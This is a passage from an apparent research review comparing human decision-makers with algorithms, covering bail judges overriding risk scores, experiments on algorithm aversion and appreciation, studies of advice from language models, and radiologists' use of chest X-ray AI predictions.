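Angelova and colleagues' findings depend heavily on the extrapolation. Without it, they could say only that between 0 and 98 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. With it, they estimate that 90 percent did worse and 10 percent did better, after allowing for chance variation. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than under the algorithm at the same release rates, an increase of about 15 percent. Extrapolating with curved lines and using more cautious bounds gave similar results.

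A rough estimate from the working paper's figures also suggests that the overrides released riskier people, on average, than they kept in jail. For every 1,000 defendants, about 84 went free although the algorithm recommended jail, and about 29 percent of them misbehaved. Another 100 or so stayed in jail although the algorithm recommended release, and only about 9 percent of these would have misbehaved if released. The 9 percent estimate could easily be wrong by ten points, but it would still be well below 29 percent.

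The researchers also estimate that 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. Random release would give a misconduct rate equal to the average risk of all defendants, which the researchers put at 14.7 percent, compared with 15.9 percent among the people who actually went free. But the 69 percent estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be below half. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much stronger.

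Angelova and colleagues also point out that if the city released everyone, the misconduct rate among released defendants would be lower than it is now. However, the number of people who misbehave would rise from about 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants because more people would be free.

### Private information used well and badly

The differences between judges were fairly stable. A judge who did one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half, so luck alone cannot explain the results.

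The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the six or so who beat the algorithm, so the researchers labelled judges "low-skill" if they were at least 90 percent likely to be worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" otherwise. The high-skill group is broader than the best 10 percent and may include some judges who were slightly worse than the algorithm. Its misconduct rate was on average 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above.

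High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often for people with similar scores, and they responded similarly to recorded facts such as probation status. To test whether private information explained the difference in skill, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The low-skill judges did worse than the model of their decisions, while the high-skill judges did better than theirs, apparently because they drew on something useful that the recorded facts did not contain.

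Consistent habits in weighing recorded facts explained only 0.7 points of the low-skill group's 3.5-point shortfall. Adding facts from the written reports raised the explained portion to 1.0 point. Most of the shortfall therefore came from decisions that the models could not predict, which is consistent with these judges reacting to noise.

Some of the mistakes were more systematic. Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whom the pretrial officer had flagged with a warning, though both predicted misconduct.

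Low-skill judges also accounted for the harsher decisions that followed an unrelated defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, and a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that the drop reached about 12 points. The high-skill judges' rate hardly moved. Across all the judges, the misconduct rate among released defendants did not detectably fall, although it should have if the stricter judges had been jailing the riskiest defendants.

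High-skill judges were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol, while low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If supervision or treatment keeps people out of trouble, some of the high-skill judges' better results came from choosing better conditions rather than from predicting better. The study cannot separate the two, because it classifies every decision as either release or jail.

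A survey of 28 of the judges fits the court data. High-skill judges gave more weight than low-skill judges to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and less to race. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict skill.

### The Dane County trial

The evidence from Dane County, Wisconsin, is much more favourable to human judgment. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment. They report that the same judge decided all the cases, with the assessment provided in a random half. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is release without any payment.

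| Dane County | Judge did not see the assessment | Judge saw the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and assessment agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released, assessment recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge set cash bail, assessment recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

When the judge did not see the assessment, the judge disagreed with it in just over 30 percent of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give an agreement rate of 70 percent for decisions made with the assessment, but that figure matches the rate for decisions made without it.) When they disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient than the assessment, whereas judges in Utah were far harsher than the same instrument.

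Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who goes on to misbehave, and setting cash bail for someone who would have behaved without it. The records do not show how often the second kind happens, but randomisation makes it possible to measure the change in its frequency. Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants would behave if released. Random assignment makes this number about the same in both halves of the trial. If the judge releases 60 of these 75 without the assessment and 62 with it, needless bail falls from 15 people to 13. Calculating this fall of two does not require knowing the total of 75.

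The assessment did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. It also did not clearly help the judge choose which recommendations to override. This is not very surprising, because seeing the assessment brought only about one decision in 18 into line with it. Even if every one of those changes had corrected a mistake, accuracy would have improved by less than six percentage points. The judge may also have learned how the scores work from the assessed cases and applied this to the others, which would make the two halves more alike, but the analysis assumes that this did not happen.

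The assessment never decided alone in the trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate bounds on how well it would have done. In most of the disagreements the judge had released the defendant, so the outcome was known. It was unknown only where the judge set bail and the assessment recommended release, which was less than a tenth of cases. The assessment alone would have set needless bail significantly more often than the judge, and would have made more mistakes overall about missed court dates and violent arrests. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

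### Why the two studies disagree

Override rates were similar in Dane County and the mid-Atlantic city, so they do not explain why overrides were harmful in one place and apparently beneficial in the other. When shown the assessment, the Dane County judge rejected 11 percent of its recommendations to release and 48 percent of its recommendations for bail. The corresponding rates in the mid-Atlantic city were 12 and 54 percent. The comparison is only approximate because the studies define release differently.

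Part of the explanation is that the studies compare judges with different things. Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would misbehave if released.

| | People released | Released and misbehaved | Needless bail | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 75 | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Algorithm, releasing as many people as the judge | 75 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Algorithm, following its own recommendations | 64 | 7 | 23 | 30 |

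Angelova and colleagues compare the judge with an algorithm that releases the same number of people, and find that the algorithm makes 25 mistakes to the judge's 29. Ben-Michael and colleagues compare the judge with the algorithm's recommendations as they stand, and find that the judge makes 29 mistakes to the algorithm's 30. An algorithm can therefore be better than a judge at ranking defendants and still give worse advice if its threshold is too strict.

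The result also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is considered to be. The main Dane County comparison treats one needless bail order as equal to one released defendant who misbehaves. In the example, if the released defendant counts as twice as bad, the judge's decisions total 41 points of harm and the algorithm's own recommendations total 37, so the recommendations now do less harm.

Giving equal weight to needless bail and to misconduct after release strongly favours leniency, because it makes bail a mistake for anyone with less than a 50 percent chance of misbehaving. Only about 5 percent of the Dane County defendants had a new violent arrest, so for that outcome, releasing everyone would produce far fewer errors than either the judge or the assessment. The method allows other weights, and county officials who worried more about crime than about needless bail might judge the assessment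 differently.

The choice of comparison can't be the whole explanation, however, because in the mid-Atlantic city the algorithm does better than the judges on either comparison. Following its recommendations exactly would have released slightly more people than the judges did (84.5 percent against 83 percent) and lowered the misconduct rate from 15.9 to 13.8 percent.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the algorithms. The city's algorithm recommended jail about as often as defendants actually stayed there. In Dane County, the Public Safety Assessment recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge set it in 25 percent of cases when not shown the advice. The city developed its algorithm using data on local defendants and updated it several times, whereas the Public Safety Assessment uses the same scoring everywhere.

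The city result is also an average over 62 judges. Individual judges may have done much better or worse than that average, and the one judge in the Dane County study might have ranked among the best of them. That judge may also have learned more about each defendant, since the city's judges usually made up their minds before the hearing. Neither study can show how much this contributed.

### Lawful aims that the score omits

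One objection to all these comparisons is that a judge who does worse at preventing misconduct may have another goal. Angelova and colleagues reply that bail judges in the city they study may lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge who detains someone for refusing to admit guilt is breaking the rules, so it is fair to count the result as a failure.

Judges might care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and then with each kind weighted by its cost to society. With these weights, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same as before. A willingness to accept more misconduct in exchange for treating racial groups more equally does not explain these poor results either. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm,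 but they tended to be the more accurate judges.

The replies are strong but incomplete. Angelova and colleagues also divided defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, and found that in every group at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. These checks would not detect a judge who released a riskier defendant because the defendant had small children to look after. The researchers accept that if judges act on such unofficial aims, the results still show that judges failed to carry out the legal task, but not necessarily that they predicted badly.

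The reply also depends on bail law narrowly limiting the aims judges may pursue. The researchers say their method would be hard to apply at sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several aims.

### Binding judges to the score

Judging by the mid-Atlantic results, making the recommendations compulsory would free about 100 of every 1,000 defendants and jail about 84 others, and roughly 15 fewer people would misbehave. This seems to support compulsion, but about 60 of the 84 newly jailed people would have behaved if released. Binding judges only to the recommendations for release would avoid jailing them, but would lose the reduction in misconduct.

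The same policy would have very different effects elsewhere. In Dane County, it would raise the share of defendants facing cash bail from about a quarter to more than a third, while in Utah it would release far more people than judges do now. A rule that requires judges to follow a score also requires them to follow the threshold local officials set for it, so the threshold needs at least as much scrutiny as the score.

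Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight rule suits all judges, because requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges. Binding only the judges who do worse than the algorithm would be better, but a court would struggle to identify them. High-skill and low-skill judges override the algorithm equally often, so a supervisor could not find the weak ones by investigating those who override most.

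Another approach is to require judges to follow the algorithm only in certain kinds of case. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the data from Kleinberg and colleagues' study with weaker assumptions about what judges want and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes. Letting an algorithm decide only where those mistakes occur gave better results than judges alone. Whether letting it decide every case was better depended on the weight given to each kind of error.

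Pressuring judges to follow recommendations seems less promising. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate soon after. Misconduct rates changed little, so the extra compliance put more people in jail for little apparent benefit.

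Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which additional facts matter and giving them regular feedback on the people they release. Designers could also build useful facts, such as the pretrial officer's warnings, into the algorithm. But designers can learn which facts are useful only while some judges remain free to depart from the algorithm's advice. If every judge followed every recommendation to jail a defendant, the court could no longer see how those defendants behave when released, or tell whether the algorithm was right about them.

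## Experiments on algorithm aversion

Court and hospital records seldom show whether a reviewer who rejected advice had information that the algorithm lacked. Laboratory experiments can rule this out by giving the person and the algorithm the same information. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" to mean preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's when the algorithm is at least as accurate. In a narrower sense, it means having this preference after seeing the algorithm make mistakes.

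Researchers often use the term "algorithm aversion" loosely. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) note that some apply it when nobody knows whether the person or the algorithm is more accurate, and even when people are more accurate and rightly prefer their own judgment. This loose usage causes much of the apparent conflict between studies.

### Betting on a model

The best-known experiments are the five studies that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015. In Study 1, 361 people at a University of Pennsylvania laboratory acted as admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each of a series of real MBA applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted the applicant's later percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

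The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups, three of which took part in a practice round of 15 applicants. The "human" group made forecasts and saw how accurate they were, the "model" group saw how accurate the model's forecasts were, and the "model-and-human" group did both. The control group skipped the round. Before seeing ten more applicants, everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

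Study 2 put 206 people in the model-and-human condition and varied how they were paid. Studies 3a and 3b recruited 410 and 1,036 online workers, who ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers. After ten practice forecasts, they bet on a single forecast that paid a dollar for the exact rank and 15 cents less for each place of error. Study 4 repeated Study 1 with 354 people who chose between the model and an earlier participant, instead of between the model and themselves.

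The model was more accurate in every study. People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the MBA task and 90 to 97 percent larger in the airline task. Of the 741 people who saw both forecasters during practice, 610 saw the model do better. Even so, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it in all four studies that tested the effect. Seeing a human perform did not significantly reduce bets on the human.

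The table compares people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model perform. The gaps are calculated from the published test statistics, assuming that about half of each sample chose the model. They would be about a tenth smaller if 30 or 70 percent had chosen it.

| Study | Saw the model win in practice | Drop in bets on the model, everyone who saw both | Drop, only those who saw the model win |
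|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (MBA, model or oneself) | 68% | 41 points | 33 points |
| 3a (airline, model or oneself) | 93% | 13 points | 10 points |
| 3b (airline, model or oneself) | 90% | 16 points | 12 points |
| 4 (MBA, model or another person) | 67% | 24 points | 17 points |

The last column is the fairest test, because about a third of the participants who saw both forecasters in Studies 1 and 4 did not see the model outperform the human, and it was understandable for them to bet on the human. Fifteen forecasts are too few for a modest advantage to show reliably.

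Among participants who saw the model perform better, the drop in Study 3a was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.11). Dietvorst and colleagues report that their earlier, similar studies had given some weaker results, so they repeated Study 3a with a much larger sample. In this repeat, Study 3b, the drop was about the same size and was significant. Study 3a was therefore probably too small to detect the effect reliably. Still, the effect in the airline task is modest, and much smaller than the one in Study 1 that made the work famous.

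### Why people gave up on the model

Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person who makes the same mistakes. In all four of their studies, seeing the model perform lowered participants' confidence in it. Seeing the human perform significantly lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4. In Study 1, average confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, was about 3.1 among people who had not seen it perform and 2.6 among those who had.

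Some of this fall was a reasonable correction. Study 1's control group expected the model to come within five percentiles of the truth 47 percent of the time, but judging by its earnings, it did so only about 18 percent of the time. Those who watched only the model expected 28 percent, which was still too high. People who saw only their own results also became less optimistic about themselves. They expected to succeed 27 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent in the control group and a true rate of 14 percent. Confidence in the model may have fallen further partly because people had expected more of it.

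People who saw both the model's forecasts and their own usually bet on themselves, even though they estimated, on average, that the model would succeed 37 percent of the time and that they would succeed 32 percent of the time. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

The size of the model's errors may also have mattered more than how much it outperformed people. The drop was larger in the MBA task, where the model was off by 23 percentiles on average, than in the airline task, where it was off by about four places and was nearly twice as accurate as people. However, students did one task and online workers did the other, so the difference may come from the participants.

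In Study 3b, every group thought the model more likely than a human to be exactly right. This contradicts an older explanation, that people hold out for a perfect forecast and think only a human can make one. Among people who expected the model to be perfect more often than they would be, 63 percent of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55 percent of those who had. Expectations of the model were still far too high. The control group thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly, but it ranked only six correctly.

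People may also believe that humans learn and algorithms do not. Participants rated humans better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and rated the model better at weighing information consistently. Yet practice helped little in Study 2, where people's average error was 29.1 percentiles during 15 practice forecasts with feedback and 28.6 on the next ten. The ratings were exploratory and do not show that believing humans learn better caused anyone to reject the model.

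Overconfidence also contributed. In Study 2, people who were paid for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the actual result, an easy target, chose the model less often than people with harder targets. They were about as confident in the model as the others were, but more confident in themselves.

Sunstein and Gaffe suggest other possible causes, including a wish to stay in control, moral discomfort with machine judgment, and a belief that experts have knowledge no algorithm can use. A person may have several of these motives at once, and researchers cannot tell them apart from a single choice between a model's judgment and the person's own.

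### Measuring the weight of advice

An all-or-nothing bet cannot show how far advice moves someone who takes it partly into account. For this, researchers ask for an estimate, show the advice and then ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, learns that an adviser said 163, and changes the guess to 152. The weight given to the advice is the 9-pound change divided by the 20-pound gap between the first guess and the advice, or 0.45. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The measure is undefined if the first guess equals the advice.

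The right weight depends on how accurate the adviser is. Let *a* be the average squared error of the person's first estimate and *b* that of the advice. If the two errors are independent and neither source is biased, a final estimate that gives the advice weight *k* has an average squared error of

(1 − *k*)² × *a* + *k*² × *b*,

which is smallest when *k* = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). For advice from one equally accurate person, *a* equals *b* and the best weight is 0.5. If the advice is the average of *n* such people, *b* is *a* ÷ *n* and the best weight is *n* ÷ (*n* + 1). With 314 people, that is 0.997, so one should practically abandon one's own guess. People typically give another person's advice a weight of only 0.30 to 0.35.

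### Lay people who prefer algorithmic advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this measure to compare responses to identical advice under two labels. In their first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds", which was one pound off. They were truthfully told either that this was the average estimate of earlier participants or that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 with the algorithm label and 149 with the human one.

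The result held for predictions of songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and of whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to favour the human advice.

Logg and colleagues tested whether the method explained the difference between their results and those of the 2015 studies. They borrowed the airline task but gave participants no information about past performance. Of those choosing between the model and another participant, 88 percent chose the model. A smaller majority, 66 percent, chose the model over their own forecast, which shows that people favoured themselves over a stranger.

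These findings are compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' results. Before any feedback, participants in the 2015 studies either preferred the model or were about evenly split. People tend to start with a fairly good opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see mistakes. They may not always lower it, since Logg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people kept agreeing with a computer's arguments after seeing it err.

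People can prefer algorithmic advice to human advice ("algorithm appreciation") and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, 671 people received advice from either one randomly chosen person or an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates. They gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24. The best weights were about 1 and 0.5, so they fell short by 0.66 for the algorithm and 0.26 for the person.

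Logg and colleagues found no preference for algorithmic advice among professionals. They compared 70 people who worked in American national security with 301 online workers on the photograph task and three forecasts. The online workers gave more weight to advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, which suggests a general reluctance to take advice more than a dislike of algorithms.

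Logg and colleagues also report that this reluctance made the professionals less accurate than the online workers when the advice came from an algorithm. That conclusion rests on three forecasts. The advice was good on whether Tesla would deliver 80,000 electric cars in 2016 and slightly helpful on the timing of Brexit. The third forecast was whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of the year. The advice put the probability at 12 percent, but a government did impose sanctions two days before the deadline, so ignoring the advice did no harm. With different questions, the professionals' caution might have helped them.

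### What the meta-analyses count as aversion

Two large meta-analyses from 2025 seem to disagree about whether people are usually averse to algorithms. Both report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. Negative values mean that people favour humans.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI (*d* = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to the individual. Otherwise they favoured humans (*d* = −0.50). At these effect sizes, if one randomly chosen person rated an AI and another rated a human, the AI would get the higher rating about 58 percent of the time in the first case and 36 percent in the second.

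This pattern fits drug alerts and bail scores because doctors and judges tend to think that each case needs individual attention. But it predicts the results of individual studies poorly. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, about 80 percent of new studies in the favourable category should find effects between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find aversion. Sorting decisions by how analytical or emotional they are did not identify where people favour AI.

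Zehnle and colleagues (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a mild average aversion among consumers (*d* = −0.21). The aversion has shrunk over two decades to almost nothing in the most recent years, especially in judgments of competence. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, so the researchers suggest that some of it comes from how academics study it.

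The two analyses contradict each other on robots. Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to physical robots than to software, while Zehnle and colleagues found that robots drew the most negative responses. The difference may come from which studies each team included. This contradiction is a reason not to rely heavily on either list of influences.

Neither average measures how often people reject correct advice. The studies behind Qin and colleagues' figures include the 2015 and 2019 experiments, but also studies of job applicants' views on whether automated interviews are fair, diners' reactions to AI in luxury restaurants and readers' trust in computer-written news. People can dislike an automated interview without having turned down a more accurate forecast.

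| Source | What counts as aversion | Must the algorithm be at least as accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) | Betting on a human after seeing the model err | Yes |
| Logg and colleagues | Moving less towards advice labelled as an algorithm's | Yes, the advice is identical |
| Qin and colleagues | Any attitude or behaviour that favours humans over AI | No |
| Zehnle and colleagues | Any less favourable consumer response to AI | No |

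Qin and colleagues also found that people favoured AI more in their attitudes than in their behaviour. A survey in which doctors or judges say they welcome an algorithm is therefore a poor guide to whether they will follow it.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

If people reject models partly because they want control, letting them change some of a model's forecasts might make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this with 288 people who predicted high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. Everyone learned that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among people who had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones, 32 percent chose the model's. That share rose to 76 percent among people who could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and to 73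 percent among those who could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts.

People used this freedom sparingly. Those who could move each forecast by ten percentiles moved it by 4.7 on average. People who saw the model's forecasts and could change them freely gave forecasts that differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing them. All the groups with some control were more accurate than the group that had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own.

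In a later study in the same paper, how much people could adjust the model hardly affected how many chose to use it. In another, people who could adjust the model kept their confidence in it after it erred, unlike people in the 2015 experiments. Limited adjustment also gave better long-term accuracy than unlimited adjustment.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) replicated the main result with a different task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They asked 280 online participants to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and time of day. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 51.1 percent chose to use them, compared with 73.9 percent of those who could change them by up to 50 bicycles.

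Bohlen and colleagues also showed half the participants graphs of how each factor affected the model's predictions. This made little difference. Of those who saw the graphs, 63.9 percent chose the model, compared with 60.2 percent of those who did not. The sample was too small to rule out a benefit of up to about 18 percentage points, and people saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose.

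Their results also show the price of giving people control.

| Bicycle forecasts | Average error |
|---|---|
| Model alone | about 80 bicycles |
| People free to change the model's forecasts | 100 |
| People who could take the model and adjust it by up to 50, or forecast alone | 110 |
| People who could take the model unchanged, or forecast alone | 128 |

On average, people who could change the model's forecasts freely did worse than the model alone. They still did better than the group that had to accept or refuse the model outright, because those who refused it made such large errors. If the model's error was about 80 bicycles an hour for those in that group who accepted it, those who refused must have missed by about 180, when average demand was 190. Some adjustments did help, since 68 participants beat the model and 67 of them had seen its predictions.

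*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments on reducing aversion. The average benefit was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. The most effective interventions changed the setting in which people encounter the algorithm (0.55), for example by telling them how many others had found it useful or by presenting the task as more objective. But an algorithm's popularity doesn't show whether its advice is right in a given case, so telling people about it could also make them accept wrong advice more often, and would help little in a hospital where most alerts are false.

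### Advice from language models

Unlike the statistical models in the older experiments, chatbots explain and discuss their advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without discussing it. The 572 participants included the human advisers.

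People rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. When they named an amount, the chatbot and the human advisers both suggested about £36, so following either would have led to similar donations. The result shows that people can rate an adviser highly without changing their behaviour, but it is not evidence of aversion because there is no correct amount to give.

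People who rate their own expertise highly seem much less likely to follow an algorithm's advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people a series of personal-finance decisions with AI-written advice that was always sound. When the AI advised on every decision, people who rated their financial skills in the top 30 percent switched to its recommendation 38.2 percent of the time, compared with 73.4 percent for the rest.

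Much of that refusal may have been harmless. Each decision had two good options, and when someone had already picked one, the AI recommended the other. A confident person who kept their original choice therefore lost nothing. The low figure is clearer evidence of resistance to advice than of under-reliance.

In a second condition, the AI withheld advice on two of the earlier decisions, and participants had read that it would advise only when this was likely to help. The self-rated experts then accepted 53.3 percent of its later recommendations, while acceptance among the others fell to 68.1 percent. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' higher acceptance to having less advice to evaluate. But in the first condition, the AI recommended the alternative good option on those two decisions, whatever the participant had chosen, so the experts may have been reacting to pointless contradiction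 rather than to the amount of advice.

People become warier as an AI system takes over more of the task. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues offered 121 people a choice of three AI advisers for everyday moral dilemmas. In follow-up scenarios, participants chose none of them 12 percent of the time when they would only consult the adviser, and 38 percent of the time when it would act on their behalf. The scenarios were hypothetical, but the pattern fits the 2018 finding that people are more willing to use an algorithm when they keep some control.

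### From online workers to professionals

These experiments are good evidence of how people respond to an unfamiliar model when they have little at stake and less than an hour with it. In Study 1 of the 2015 paper, betting on themselves rather than the model cost participants 40 cents on average. Doctors and judges differ from these participants in ways that could make aversion weaker or stronger.

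Participants in the 2015 studies had to decide in advance whether to use the model for all their forecasts or none. Professionals usually see each recommendation before deciding whether to follow it, so a judge can follow one score and reject the next. Their situation is closer to the 2018 condition in which people could use the model's forecasts as they liked, and those people stayed fairly close to the model. The 2015 results therefore probably overstate how completely a professional would abandon a tool after seeing it fail.

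Participants in the experiments saw the result of every practice forecast, whereas judges mostly notice a low risk score when it turns out to be wrong. If seeing mistakes drives people away from accurate models, this one-sided feedback should make the problem worse. Most drug alerts really are wrong, so doctors who lose confidence in them are not showing the aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues studied.

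Professionals also have reputations to protect. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents an economic model in which workers override an algorithm even when their own information is less accurate. A worker who never disagrees with the algorithm may struggle to justify keeping the job, so workers sometimes override it to show skill. In the model, they do this more when the algorithm's accuracy is more uncertain. This motive could not have affected anonymous online workers, although people in the 2015 studies were more willing to bet on the algorithm against a stranger than against themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whom an algorithm threatens to replace.

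The finding that mistakes reduce trust in a model probably applies to professionals too, though the experiments provide little evidence of how strongly. Lay people's preference for algorithmic advice is a much less reliable guide to professionals' behavior, because the national security professionals did not share it and people who considered themselves good with money took far less advice than everyone else.

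## Why experts give too little weight to advice they have read

Professionals can take an algorithm's advice seriously, change their minds a little, and still end up no more accurate than before. The national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment moved too little towards good advice, but the experiment had only three forecasts, too few to show why. A much larger experiment with radiologists gives a better idea of the reason, because for many cases it recorded the same radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the advice.

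### The chest X-ray experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. For some readings, the radiologists also saw predictions from CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 X-rays. CheXpert gives the probability that a patient has each of several conditions. Its only input is the image, while radiologists usually also have the patient's history, such as the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

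Radiologists in the experiment saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. For each medical condition, they estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether to treat or follow up.

Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

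Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists who saw both the image and the history. The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. These results held when the researchers kept only the cases on which the panel was clear.

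The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions shrank the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18 percent, so they did not ignore it. But seeing the predictions did not make them more accurate on average, and it slowed them down by about 4 percent. Seeing the patient's history reduced their average error by 4 percent. Angelova and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of the study, wrote that AI predictions improved decisions only when the history was included, but in the latest version the interaction between AI predictions and patient history is not significant.

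Distrust does not explain the result very well. The researchers had told the radiologists how the AI compared with doctors in earlier research and shown them 50 examples of its output. Only 16 percent of the radiologists later called it inaccurate. Cash bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference.

The average was zero because gains and losses offset each other. Radiologists improved when the AI strongly predicted that a condition was absent, and got worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. They also seemed to get worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. The evidence for this last pattern is weaker, because radiologists who read the same X-ray a second time will tend to move away from an extreme first answer even without advice.

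### Two errors in combining evidence

More information should never hurt a reader who combines it correctly. To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people update their beliefs. It works with odds, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent, so a probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. Taking logarithms lets a reader combine separate pieces of evidence by adding them:

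log odds after seeing the AI = *d* × own log odds + *b* × evidence from the AI.

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of a ratio: how likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition, divided by how likely it would be if the patient did not. For a correct reader, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the evidence includes only what the AI adds to what the reader already knows. The radiologist and the AI are looking at the same X-ray, so a shadow that both have noticed should count only once.

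In the version of the model that best fitted the radiologists' answers, they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight (*b* = 0.26) and their own opinion nearly full weight (*d* = 0.88). They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Versions in which they allowed for the overlap between the two fitted much worse.

An invented case shows how the two errors interact. Each doubling of the odds adds one point and each halving subtracts one, as in base-2 logarithms. One patient in nine has the condition, so the odds start at 1 to 8, or −3 points. A shadow on the X-ray adds 2 points and a persistent cough in the history adds 1. The radiologist's total is 0, which is even odds, or 50 percent.

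The AI uses the same shadow but not the cough. It also uses a faint texture that the radiologist cannot see, whose points may be positive or negative. Only the texture is new to the radiologist, so a correct reader adds just its points to 0. A reader who treats the AI as independent also adds the shadow's 2 points a second time. A reader who underweights the AI multiplies whatever they add by 0.26.

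| Texture | AI's prediction | Correct answer | Underweights the AI | Counts the shadow twice | Makes both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 point | 50% | 67% | 54% | 89% | 63% |
| −1 point | 20% | 33% | 46% | 67% | 54% |
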